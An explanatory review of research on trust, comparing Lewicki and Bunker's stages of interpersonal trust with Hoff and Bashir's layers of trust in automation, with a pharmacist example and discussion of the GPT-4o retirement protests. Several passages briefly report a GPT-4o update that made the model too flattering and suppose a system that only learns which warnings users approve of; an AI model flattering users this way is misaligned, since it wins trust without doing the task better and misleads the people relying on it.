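*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that such steps might help because the injured person asks whether the cause of the violation is likely to recur. A full apology, compensation or a change in how things are done may persuade her that it isn't, if the other person offers it voluntarily. She then sees him as fairer and trusts him more. If Tomas pays for Marta's lost sales and starts setting her order aside each night before he sells anything else, she has some reason to think that he won't sell her bread again. If he does so only after she threatens to sue,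 she learns mainly that he responds to threats.

Lewicki came to think that Chutes and Ladders was a poor model of long relationships, because a player who slides down ten squares is in the same position as one who has never been higher, whereas people remember what happened. Lewicki and his co-authors predicted that repairing trust would take longer than building it, because the injured person now also has reasons for distrust. In *On Reconstructing Trust*, Weber and Carter found from in-depth interviews that many relationships recover from serious violations but in a changed form. If Marta and Tomas stay in business together after what happened with the lease, they may do so with a written agreement that neither wanted before.

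There is little evidence on how to repair trust. Lewicki says that researchers recommend remedies based on very short studies, and that nobody knows whether the remedies work or for how long. He says an apology, for example, may or may not return trust to its previous level. A 2004 study by Peter Kim and colleagues suggests that people find failures of integrity harder to forgive than failures of competence. If so, Marta would forgive a badly baked batch more easily than stale bread sold as fresh. Lewicki thinks it is unclear whether that difference lasts.

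### Whether trust starts from calculation

Lewicki and Bunker's first premise is that people begin to trust each other by weighing gains and losses. They make this claim about professional relationships, so a child's trust in a parent doesn't contradict it. The claim is plausible for strangers who do business, since they have little else to base trust on.

Experiments with strangers fit the stages less neatly. Lewicki and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg and co-authors in which many participants risked money on another player, although they had little sign that the other player would give anything back. If they had calculated only from what they knew of the other player, they would have had little reason to take the risk. Other researchers have argued that trust often starts at a moderate or high level because of a person's general readiness to trust, the other's reputation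 or role, or the institutions around them both.

Lewicki and Bunker can account for some of this. Reputation is part of their calculus stage, and they allow for a mildly positive first impression. They could also say that the players who risked money had calculated that most people are decent. But if every reason for trusting a stranger counts as calculation, the premise that trust begins with calculation can't be wrong and explains very little. If calculation instead means weighing what this particular stranger would gain or lose, some trust between strangers seems to have another source.

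Researchers who agree that trust starts with calculation disagree about what people calculate. Denise Rousseau, Sim Sitkin and co-authors (1998) rejected deterrence as a basis for trust. They saw initial trust as a substitute for control, so someone who relies on the threat of punishment is controlling the other person and not yet trusting him. They kept calculus-based trust, but based it on credible information about a person's intentions or competence as well as on deterrents. Marta would trust Tomas in this sense if another café owner had told her that he was honest and baked well, but not if her only reason were a penalty clause.

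### Whether the three kinds are distinct

Researchers have tested whether people experience three kinds of trust by writing questionnaire items for each kind and applying factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. One item might say that a colleague would lose too much by letting me down, and another that he and I want the same things. If the kinds are distinct, answers to the first item should correlate more strongly with answers to other items about gains and losses than with answers to items about shared aims.

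Lewicki and Maura Stevenson made a preliminary attempt to measure the three types of trust in 1998. Each respondent answered the items about two of four people: a co-worker they worked well with, the person they trusted most, someone who had seriously violated their trust, and someone they dealt with professionally. According to Lewicki and colleagues, the answers fell into three groups, as the model predicts. Identification-based trust was highest for the person respondents trusted most. Calculus-based trust was highest for the professional contact, for whom identification-based trust was low. The results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent.

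The three groups of answers also correlated moderately strongly with one another, so people who rated a co-worker high on one kind of trust tended to rate that co-worker high on the others. This suggests that the answers belong to one larger attitude, which people may hold for several kinds of reasons, but it is also compatible with three kinds of trust.

In 2006 Daniel McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi reported three more studies. The first again found calculus-based, knowledge-based and identification-based trust, but the calculus-based items that grouped together were mostly about deterrence. They measured the fear of loss that Shapiro and colleagues had described, and much less the balance of gains and losses that Lewicki and Bunker had replaced it with. The study also found the affect-based trust that McAllister had described in 1995, which rests on an emotional bond.

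The researchers then compared different kinds of relationship: the person one trusts most, a valued co-worker, a professional and someone who has violated one's trust. The items measuring calculus-based trust did not form a consistent scale across these relationships, whether it was defined as deterrence or as a balance of gains and losses, so the researchers dropped it. Their second study supported the other three kinds of trust but did not confirm calculus-based trust. In the third study, which followed relationships over time, those three kinds predicted different outcomes.

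This could be a fault in the items. A statement about what a person would lose by cheating may mean different things when applied to an accountant and to a spouse. Respondents might agree with it about the accountant because they have thought about his licence, and about the spouse because they have never thought of her cheating them. A stage model needs a measure that works in both cases, because it claims that a relationship like the one with the accountant can become more like the one with the spouse. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell whether calculus-based trust has faded or respondents are interpreting the items differently.

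The result for affect-based trust also fits Lewicki and Bunker's account poorly. They treat strong feeling as part of what brings two people to identification, but these studies found that the emotional bond and the shared values were separable. For example, Marta may be very fond of a sister whose values she doesn't share, and she may agree with a fellow campaigner on everything that matters without feeling much for him.

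### Whether they come in order

The questionnaires that compare relationships can't show which kind of trust came first. People scored highest on identification for the person they trusted most, but this may be because they grew closer over years of acquaintance, or because they shared the same values from the start and became close as a result.

McAllister's 1995 study of trust in organisations supports part of the sequence. It suggested that trust based on beliefs about a person comes before trust based on feeling. The longitudinal study of 2006 also showed that trust develops within relationships over time. However, it measured only the kinds of trust that had held up in earlier tests. The researchers had no working measure of trust based on calculation, so they could not show that trust begins there, which is the premise the whole sequence depends on.

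Rousseau and co-authors proposed a model with two main kinds of trust, calculus-based and relational, rather than separate stages. Relational trust covers both emotional attachment and identification. It begins to build whenever two people deal with each other repeatedly, as each finds the other dependable and comes to care about them. Calculus-based trust makes up most of the total early on and less later, but the two kinds overlap throughout. In Marta's first month with Tomas, perhaps four-fifths of her trust rests on what he would lose by cheating her. After ten years perhaps a fifth does, though she never switched from one kind of trust to the other.

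The character of a person's trust should change fairly quickly if Lewicki and Bunker are right about frame changes, and gradually if Rousseau and co-authors are right. Testing this requires repeated measurements of each relationship, because an average over many relationships would hide the difference. Suppose ten pairs of colleagues switch abruptly from calculus-based to knowledge-based trust, one pair per month over ten months. The group's average would rise by a tenth of the full amount each month, as it would if all ten pairs had changed gradually over the same period.

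Hardly anyone has collected data of this kind. Most research on trust between people measures trust at a single point in time, as research on automation does, and Lewicki and colleagues observe that laboratory studies of how trust develops are typically short and concern market transactions. Trust based on identification is unlikely to appear in such studies. Lewicki and colleagues recommend using diaries and interviews alongside surveys, partly because a rating of 3 or 4 out of 5 doesn't show what the trust is based on. By 2006, there was no specific measure of Rousseau's two kinds of trust, so the overlapping model was no better tested than the stages.

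Later writers have used only some of these categories. Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members*, paired knowledge-based trust with swift trust, the trust that members of a new team extend before they know one another. Wiethoff, writing about partnerships, describes only two types of trust that grow as a relationship develops, one of which is calculus-based trust.

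### Lewicki's revision

Lewicki says in *Trust dynamics and repair* that by 2017 he and his colleagues had dropped the middle stage, knowledge-based trust. It had been the hardest of the three to measure, and they eventually decided that knowledge was a feature of the relationship rather than a form of trust. Researchers can measure how well one person knows another and can predict their reactions, but Lewicki thinks this knowledge drives trust without being a component of it.

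This fits the example of the friend who is always late, since someone who knows his habits can trust him to come to dinner but not to collect a child from school. It is harder to reconcile with the 2006 studies, in which factor analysis supported knowledge-based trust but not calculus-based trust. But factor analysis shows only that the answers to a set of items are correlated. Items about how well one can predict a colleague could form a consistent group and still measure acquaintance rather than trust. Whether knowledge counts as trust depends on the definition, and under the one Lewicki and Bunker adopted in 1996, it probably does not.

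Lewicki still regarded calculus-based and identification-based trust as real kinds of trust, but he thought both needed clearer definitions and identification needed more research. He no longer treated them as successive stages. When Gillespie asked whether they were the two ends of a continuum, he answered that the relation was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Someone may trust a stranger immediately because they share a nationality or profession, before either has any basis for calculation. Trust in a long marriage may rest mostly on history and common identity but still have a transactional side. Lewicki trusted his wife to care for their children but not to tidy his study, because she might throw out a research paper in progress. The mixture of the two kinds differs at the beginning, middle and end of a relationship, and Lewicki said nobody had yet modelled how.

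## Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust in automation

*Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) sorts the influences on a person's trust in an automated system into three layers. Dispositional trust is the person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use, including the person's own state at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system from its reputation and from using it. Hoff and Bashir mainly explain why trust varies between people, settings and systems, whereas Lewicki and Bunker describe how a relationship changes over time.

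### The review behind the model

Hoff and Bashir reviewed research from January 2002 to June 2013. They included only papers that reported an experiment in which people worked with an automated system to achieve a goal. The experiment also had to measure how trust, or a behaviour related to trust, varied with another variable. This left 101 papers containing 127 studies.

These rules exclude a poll that asks people whether they would ride in a driverless car, because the respondents haven't used one. But the rules allow experiments that measured only behaviour, so some of the evidence may be about reliance rather than trust.

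Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model builds on three components of trust that Marsh and Dibben identified in 2003 (Borg, 2024, *Trust Calibration in IDEs*). Hoff and Bashir's review uses these components to organise a scattered literature, but it doesn't test statistically whether trust has three layers rather than some other number.

### What belongs to each layer

| Layer | Main factors |
|---|---|
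| Dispositional | Culture, age, gender, personality |
| Situational, external | Type and complexity of the system, difficulty of the task, workload, risk |
| Situational, internal | Self-confidence, expertise in the task, mood |
| Initial learned (before use) | Reputation of the system or brand, experience with similar systems, understanding of the technology |
| Dynamic learned (during use) | How the system performs |

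Dispositional trust changes little over time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists several findings on it. In one study, Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust an automated decision aid. Extroverted people tend to trust automation more, and neurotic people less. Older adults tend to have better calibrated trust in decision aids, so dispositional factors can affect both how much people trust automation and how well that trust matches its capability.

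Expertise belongs to the situational layer because it depends on the task. For example, a radiologist is an expert when reading a chest scan but not when planning a route. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a system's good reputation may raise a user's initial trust in it, while the user's expertise in the work it has taken over may lower that trust.

Some situational factors, such as workload, can affect reliance without affecting trust. Hoff and Bashir expect trust to affect reliance more when a system is too complex to understand fully and when the user can choose whether to use it.

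### A day with a prescription checker

Nadia is a pharmacist at a hospital that has just bought a program to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. She is wary of automation and would rate her trust in a system she knew nothing about at 40 out of 100. But pharmacists at another hospital have praised this program, and an earlier product from the same company served her well, so she starts at 60. Her colleague Owen has heard the same praise and used the same earlier product, but he trusts new machines more readily and starts at 80.

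Her first prescriptions are for heart drugs, which she knows well. She is confident she can catch a bad combination herself, and her trust in the program's answers is about 55. At ten o'clock she gets a prescription for cancer drugs, which she rarely handles, and her trust rises to 65. She has learned nothing new about the program, so the rise comes only from the change in task and how much she knows about it.

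By noon the program has checked 40 prescriptions and she has agreed with it every time, so her trust is now about 70. After lunch it misses a well-known interaction between a blood thinner and an antibiotic, and her trust drops to 45. At four o'clock two colleagues go home ill and prescriptions pile up. She starts accepting the program's answers without checking them, although her trust is still only 45. The last prescription of the day is for a newborn, and she checks it by hand because a mistake could be fatal.

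All three layers affected Nadia's trust throughout the day. She stayed wary after hearing the program praised, and its reputation still influenced her after she began to use it. Hoff and Bashir give no formula for combining the layers, so nobody could say how much of her 45 came from each. A researcher can only vary one influence while holding the others as steady as possible. Comparing Nadia with Owen on the same prescription mostly shows the effect of disposition, since they had the same information. Comparing her trust on heart drugs and cancer drugs within the same hour mostly shows the effect of the situation.

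Still, *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes the three components as highly interrelated and not completely separable. For example, Nadia might judge the missed interaction more harshly than Owen because she expected trouble, in which case her disposition affects what she learns.

### Why the layers are not stages

Of the three layers, only learned trust is divided into what forms before the user begins and what forms after. Nadia doesn't finish with dispositional trust and move on to situational trust, though diagrams of the model can suggest such a sequence. Borg's simplified version puts dispositional, situational and initial learned trust on the left, before the user begins, and dynamic learned trust on the right.

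Once she starts using the program, her trust affects how much she relies on it, and relying on it in turn affects her trust, as Lee and See describe. Dynamic learned trust is the layer that changes during this process.

In Lewicki and Bunker's account, the basis of trust changes. The café owner Marta first trusts her baker because he would lose money by cheating her, and later because she knows him. In Hoff and Bashir's model, a person's level of trust in the system and knowledge about it change during use. Nadia's reasons for trusting the system on Friday may be of the same kind as on Monday, but based on more prescriptions.

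The causes of change also differ. Two people build trust together, whereas Nadia's trust can grow even if the program has no information about her and treats every pharmacist alike. Her trust can also fall because she has moved to a task she knows better, even if the program hasn't failed, whereas Marta falls back a stage only after Tomas disappoints her.

Hoff and Bashir's layers have no highest stage, unlike Lewicki and Bunker's sequence, which has one that most relationships never reach. Dynamic learned trust can keep changing for as long as a person uses the system, and after ten years Nadia's disposition and situation would still affect her trust. The model therefore doesn't define a mature user. Someone whose trust has been steady for years may be well calibrated or may have stopped noticing mistakes.

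### Two findings about users and design

In a 2008 experiment on the difference between dispositional and learned trust, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. Students perceived the aid differently even when its actual characteristics were the same. These perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the aid's characteristics explained.

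Merritt and Ilgen also asked the same six questions about trust at different times. The answers reflected a general disposition at one point and a judgement based on experience at another, and these two kinds of trust related differently to other variables. This supports treating the layers separately. The 52% is less conclusive, because the students reported both their perceptions and their trust. A student who liked the aid might have rated it highly on everything.

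An experiment published within the review's period tested whether people trust a health decision aid more if it has human features. Pak (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, compared younger and older adults and expected the human features to affect the older adults more. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that including an image of a person significantly changed how people perceived an aid, even though its reliability and presentation of information were the same. The prediction about age seems to have been wrong, since *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* reports that older adults are less likely to be swayed by a picture of a human expert.

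Hoff and Bashir drew design recommendations from findings like these. To increase trust, they suggest making automation more humanlike, more polite and easier to use. They also advise designers to consider the age, gender, culture and personality of the expected users, since people respond differently to the same feature. They recommend giving users accurate, continuing feedback about how reliable the system is and what affects its reliability. If the system makes a mistake early on, or on a task that looks easy, it should give users an additional explanation so that they don't abandon it.

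Only some of this advice helps with calibration. If Nadia's trust already matched what the program can do, a photograph of a friendly doctor would cause overtrust. Feedback that the program often misses interactions with new drugs would lower her trust where it should be lower. Pak says that people should trust and use only reliable aids, but a photograph raises trust in an unreliable aid just as much.

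### What later meta-analyses found

Before Hoff and Bashir's review, Peter Hancock and co-authors published a meta-analysis of trust in robots, combining the results of many studies to estimate how strongly different factors were associated with trust. They grouped these factors into those related to the robot, the person and the environment. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports that the robot and its performance had the strongest association with trust.

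Hancock's group did the same for automation in 2016, using 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 others. In the comparisons, factors related to the person and to the automation had effects of similar size, 0.49 and 0.53 of a standard deviation. The correlations differed more, averaging 0.16 for the person and 0.41 for the automation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, here about 3% and 17%.

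These results fit the importance Hoff and Bashir give to a system's performance during use. They also suggest that a personality questionnaire is a poor way to predict how much someone will trust a given system. The categories don't correspond exactly to the layers, though. Nadia's mood and personality would both count as related to the person, but her mood is situational and her personality is dispositional.

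The 2016 meta-analysis had too few results on the environment to estimate its effect. The external half of the situational layer, including workload and risk, therefore had the least support, although these conditions differ most between a laboratory and a busy hospital.

Trust between people seems to depend on different things from trust in machines. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined 2,185 effects from 338 studies of interpersonal trust. In the experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were the person's reputation and how close the two people were. A machine can have a reputation, but it is less clear what it would mean for a user to be close to a prescription checker.

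### How long disposition matters

Hoff and Bashir expected dispositional trust to influence learned trust most before a person has used the system. This makes sense because a new user has little else to go on. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, cite earlier evidence that people's disposition affected how trustworthy they judged automation to be before they used it, but not after extended exposure.

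Their own experiment suggests that disposition can also affect how trust changes. Forty-nine students lent real money to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who ran through a virtual maze to earn more. The partner returned the promised amount for three rounds, then withheld part of it for two. Average trust rose by 0.27 points a round at first and fell by 1.06 points after the first broken promise. The students' dispositional trust predicted these changes.

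The study is small, and its questionnaires measured trust in other people, with one item reading "Trust others". Hoff and Bashir's dispositional trust is a tendency to trust automation, which may be different, since someone can be suspicious of strangers but comfortable with machines. The researchers also told students that the robot protected its own interests, which few users would assume about a prescription checker.

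*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for an automated threat detector. The researchers divided people into three groups by how their trust changed during use. One group, the "disbelievers", tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the system. A model based on seven personal characteristics identified a person's group correctly 70% of the time. How much better this is than guessing depends on the group sizes. If the largest group held 60% of people, always guessing that group would be right 60% of the time.

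Later writers have also changed what "situational trust" means. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, it is the trust a driver shows in a specific situation at a specific time, and it depends partly on how the car behaves there. Hoff and Bashir would place the car's behaviour under dynamic learned trust. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) combines the two layers in its title. The researchers varied both how well the car performed (95%, 80% or 70%) and whether drivers began with too much trust or too little. That is reasonable for measuring how much a driver trusts the car at a given moment, but such studies don't isolate the effect of the situation on what they call "situational trust".

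### Frameworks that turn the layers into phases

Some researchers have arranged parts of the model in order of time. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, describe a 2021 framework for driving automation with four successive stages:

- Dispositional trust is the person's general propensity to trust, shaped by personality, culture and early experience.
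- Initial trust begins once she knows something about the system but has not yet used it.
- Ongoing trust changes while she uses it, in response to how it behaves and the conditions of use.
- Post-task trust is what remains afterwards, and it can influence her initial trust in other systems.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four stages to AI systems more generally. Unlike Hoff and Bashir's layers, the stages include post-task trust and don't treat situational trust as a separate category. Instead, the conditions of use influence ongoing trust.

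Cui and colleagues tested whether trust has the same structure before and after use. Lee and See had distinguished trust based on a system's performance, on how it works, and on the purpose its designers gave it. The questionnaire answers fitted three such dimensions after use but only two before it. People may make finer distinctions once they have used a system, but the difference may also come from the products. The researchers asked about initial trust in products not yet on the market, such as highly automated cars, and about trust after use in familiar ones, such as phone navigation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people about the same product before and after they used it.

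These phases also follow a different kind of sequence from Lewicki and Bunker's stages. Marta might buy bread for 20 years and never get past calculus-based trust, so it could be wrong to say that a relationship has reached the next stage. Nadia, by contrast, enters the ongoing phase as soon as she checks her first prescription with the program, however little she has learned. When she goes home, she has post-task trust, which she brings back to the same program on Tuesday morning.

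## Whether the stages can apply to a machine

Lewicki and Bunker's calculus stage assumes that the trusted person has something to lose, the knowledge stage assumes that the person is predictable, and the identification stage assumes that the person shares the truster's aims. Many machines are predictable, but it is less clear what a machine could lose or want.

Studies that apply these stages to AI by name are hard to find. Researchers who adapt theories of trust between people to machines usually start from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who held that people judge one another's ability, integrity and benevolence. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, explain that Lee and See changed these to performance, process and purpose for automation, because a machine without intentions can't be benevolent. Adapting the stages requires similar changes, and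 so far the case for them rests more on argument than on tests.

### What a machine could lose

The café owner Marta trusts her baker early on because he would lose her business if he cheated her. The pharmacist Nadia doesn't have that reason to trust her prescription checker. If it misses a dangerous interaction, a patient may die and Nadia may lose her job, but the program loses nothing. Developers can penalise an AI system for bad outputs during training, which changes how it behaves afterwards, but the baker behaves well because he foresees a loss.

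The company that sells the program does have something to lose. Suppose the hospital pays it 40,000 a year and would otherwise stay for another five years, so the contract is worth 200,000. The company could save 30,000 by skipping this year's update to the list of interactions. If the hospital were certain to notice and leave, the company would lose far more than it saved. But if the chance of that is only 10%, the expected loss is 20,000, and the threat of losing the contract no longer deters the company. The chance could be that low because Nadia may never learn that the program missed an interaction, whereas Marta can tell that bread is stale by biting into it.

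Deterrence also affects only what the company decides, and nobody there decided to miss the interaction between a blood thinner and an antibiotic on Nadia's first afternoon. A company that fears losing customers may test its program more thoroughly, which should make such misses rarer, but it can't choose to avoid each one the way the baker can choose not to sell yesterday's loaves.

Lewicki and Bunker's calculus includes benefits as well as penalties, and a user can weigh her own gains and losses. Nadia might compare the two hours a day that the program saves her with the harm its mistakes could do. But she learns less from this calculation than Marta, who judges how likely the baker is to cheat by working out what he would lose. Nadia needs an idea of how often the program is wrong before she can judge whether it is worth using. She gets that from test reports or experience, so her calculation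 depends on knowledge from the start.

Some researchers have extended this kind of accounting to machines anyway. *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* (2019) uses interdependence theory, which analyses the possible outcomes of an interaction, to identify when a person has to trust a machine. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) propose that people and machines build up "relationship equity" as they work together, a running balance of the costs and benefits of what each has done for the other. This balance influences whether they rely on informal understandings or formal agreements. In this model the machine also monitors the person and adjusts its trust in them. A program could do something like this by checking Nadia's entries more often after she makes a mistake, but it would still have nothing at stake.

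### What a user can come to know

Knowledge-based trust is easier to apply to machines. A stable program is in some ways easier to know than a baker, since it doesn't get tired or hide its motives. After a few months Nadia may know that the checker is good with heart drugs and poor with drugs released this year. As with a person, she needs varied experience to learn this. The example also fits Lewicki's later view that knowledge drives trust but isn't a kind of trust, since what Nadia learns raises her trust in the checker for heart drugs and lowers it for new ones.

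The stages fit systems with variable output less well. Suppose the hospital adds an assistant based on a language model that answers a certain dosage question correctly nine times out of ten, with no sign of which answers are wrong. Nadia can learn this rate and calibrate her trust on average, but she can't predict whether the next answer will be right the way Marta can predict that her baker will be slow after a holiday. More experience with the assistant will help her do that only if its errors follow some pattern, such as being more common when a patient takes many drugs.

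Frequent revision causes a different problem, because the system a user has learned may no longer exist. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, the default language model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. That September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who knew well how GPT-4o behaved could no longer be sure she was talking to it.

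A user also has to decide whether what she knows about one machine applies to others. In an experiment that de Visser and colleagues describe, people supervised four drones that identified targets. For one group, all four drones were always right, while for another, three were always right and the fourth was right only 70% of the time. When the researchers told participants how accurate each drone was, the second group trusted the faulty drone much less than the others. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less than the first group did, and checked their answers more often.

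The researchers consider this a bias, and in the experiment it was, but in practice it might be sensible. If four drones run the same software, a fault in one is evidence about the rest, whereas a stale loaf from one baker is weak evidence about other bakers. Knowledge-based trust between people is trust in a particular person, but with a machine it may be trust in one device, a version of its software or everything a company makes.

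### The argument that people can only rely on machines

Identification-based trust requires a partner whose aims a person can share. Some philosophers think that machines have no aims and that people therefore can't trust them at any stage.

Their argument draws on a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier made in 1986 between trust and mere reliance. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

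1. To trust someone is to rely on their good will, or on a similar motive, and so to be open to betrayal.
2. A machine has no will, so it can neither wish anyone well nor betray them.
3. People can therefore rely on machines but can't trust them.

Baltes and colleagues report that most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, though they disagree about what it is. Vulnerability to betrayal is a common candidate. Some philosophers add that a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by him but not betrayed. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations of an AI system's output are a form of monitoring, so they can't contribute directly to trust, even though designers often provide them to increase it.

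*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three accounts of trust between people. In all three, the person who trusts is confident that the other person will do something, believes they are competent to do it, is vulnerable to what they do and may feel betrayed if they fail. The accounts differ on the trusted person's motive. The rational account requires no particular motive, the affective account requires good will, and the normative account requires a commitment to the relationship. Ryan concludes that AI does not meet the affective or normative requirements because it has no emotions and bears no responsibility for its actions. It can meet the rational account's requirements, but Ryan thinks that account describes reliance rather than trust.

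*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) supports the claim that machines have no will, observing that morality influences what people do when others trust them but not what technology does. A baker might deliver on a snowy morning because he knows that Marta is counting on him, but a prescription checker runs the same way whether or not anyone relies on it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, went further and called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense.

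The conclusion follows from the two premises, and the easier one to reject is the claim that trust involves good will. Lee and See's definition doesn't require good will, so Nadia can trust her checker in their sense. To this extent, the dispute is about what "trust" means. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) makes a similar point about policy, where people with different worldviews mean different things by "trustworthy AI".

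Lewicki and Bunker adopted a definition of trust that concerns another's motives. If a machine has no motives, then nobody can trust it under this definition, even at the calculus stage. A researcher who wants to apply the stages to machines has to replace the definition first, and it is unclear whether the stages would then still describe the same thing.

### Replies to the argument

One reply to the philosophical objection is that people treat machines as social partners anyway. *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* cites research by Clifford Nass and others showing that people apply rules of thumb from human relationships to machines. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) distinguishes epistemic trust, which concerns competence and reliability, from social trust, which concerns benevolence and belonging to the same group. It argues that language models trigger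 the dynamics of interpersonal trust because they converse like people.

This shows that people can have the attitude, but not that it makes sense. A driver may feel betrayed when her car won't start, and Ryan could say she is mistaken about cars. A psychologist studying how users' trust develops can set that mistake aside, because the feeling can still affect what the driver does next. But the mistake matters a great deal to someone asking whether users should trust a system in this way.

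*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that people more readily trust AI with technical tasks such as data analysis than with tasks that need social and emotional intelligence. People can also believe a machine has good values and still not want it to act for them. In another study that de Visser and colleagues describe, people questioned an AI agent about moral problems to find out whether they could trust it. The agent appeared either as a humanlike robot or on a web page. People rated its moral competence and trustworthiness highly, but found it lacking because it couldn't justify its judgements, and they had little intention of relying on it in future.

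Another reply accepts that machines have no will and directs trust to the people behind them. McGrath and colleagues point out that purpose, in Lee and See's account, refers to the designer's intention. Designers can betray people. If the company had set Nadia's checker to play down the risks of one manufacturer's drugs, it would have betrayed every pharmacist who used it. According to Baltes and colleagues, Manzini and co-authors argue that users need evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and external oversight.

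Ryan can accept this, because it makes people the object of trust and treats the machine as something they made. But it is of limited use to Nadia. The company may mean well and its program may still miss interactions, so trust in the designers can't replace knowledge of the system. She is also one of thousands of pharmacists who use the program, most of whom its designers will never meet, so any good will the designers have is towards pharmacists in general.

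The boldest reply is that some machines have aims. Developers train some AI systems towards stated values, such as honesty or the user's welfare. Such a system may have something like an aim if it produces the same kind of outcome in many situations, even when a different response would be easier or more pleasing. For example, an assistant trained to protect patients might question a dose that the prescribing doctor has already confirmed twice.

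This is an aim in a thin sense, and good will in Baier's sense probably requires more. It may be enough for part of what Lewicki and Bunker mean by identification, since one party could act for the other in cases they hadn't discussed. In practice, it is hard to tell a shared aim from a predictable habit. Nadia can judge only by the assistant's behaviour, and a system that had merely learned which warnings pharmacists approve of might behave the same way until the warnings they approved of were no longer the safe ones. Marta also has to infer her baker's values from what he does, but she knows from her own case how people tend to act on the values they hold, and Nadia has no such guide to a language model.

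### Trust as a relationship with a responsive system

Some researchers think that the stages of human relationships are less useful than the broader idea that trust is relational. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, review recent research and argue that its focus on calibrating trust leaves out how people and automation influence each other. Their goal is to support a continuing process of trusting, through automation that responds to the people it works with, rather than to maximise or calibrate trust. They suggest that the ability to resolve conflicting goals may become more relevant to design than reliability.

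Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and give useful responses in varied situations within specific goal environments. Suppose Nadia always dismisses a certain warning for patients on dialysis. A responsive checker would detect the pattern and offer to stop showing her the warning, but would still interrupt her when one patient's results were unusual. It would also notify her when it had no data on a new drug, so that she didn't have to find that in the terms of use.

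Their criteria for a responsive machine include clear division of tasks, attention to context and knowledge of the person's preferences. The machine should also put shared goals ahead of the user's when the two conflict. At four o'clock Nadia may want to clear her queue while the hospital wants no missed interactions, and a checker that met this criterion would slow her down. Its behavior resembles identification with the hospital more than with Nadia. The criteria are preliminary. The team derived them from 15 known problems in work with machines, found support for them in earlier studies, and planned to test a scoring guide with human participants.

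A relational account explains how users can change the system as well as their opinion of it, which Hoff and Bashir's layers leave out. It also doesn't require good will. But giving up calibration as a goal is risky, because a system that adapts to its users may gain their trust without getting better at the task. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, for example, responded to people in the wrong way. Nadia would still need to know whether the checker had stopped showing her a warning because it was useless or because she disliked it.

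### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Most of the remaining posts fitted none of the study's categories. Some users mourned the model as a dead friend. One had given it a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

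*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Lai's evidence is more mixed. Some people had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and one said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. These users had something close to knowledge-based trust, and OpenAI had made their knowledge useless. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English speakers, some people also missed a friend, while others complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly.

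The attachment seems different from identification-based trust. The users Lai quotes write mainly about warmth, comfort and continuity. They say little about letting GPT-4o make decisions for them, and nothing in the posts shows whether it shared their aims. Their feelings are closer to McAllister's affect-based trust, since people can bond emotionally without sharing values.

The accusations of betrayal also fit the argument about reliance fairly well. Users directed them at OpenAI and its chief executive, and one called the removal a "really great way to lose our trust forever". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than other posts did (27.7% against 14.9%). This suggests that at least some users thought the company owed them something. It is weaker evidence about how they saw the model, because the model had been taken from them and had not let them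 down. Testing whether people can feel betrayed by a chatbot would require a case in which the chatbot itself did the harm.

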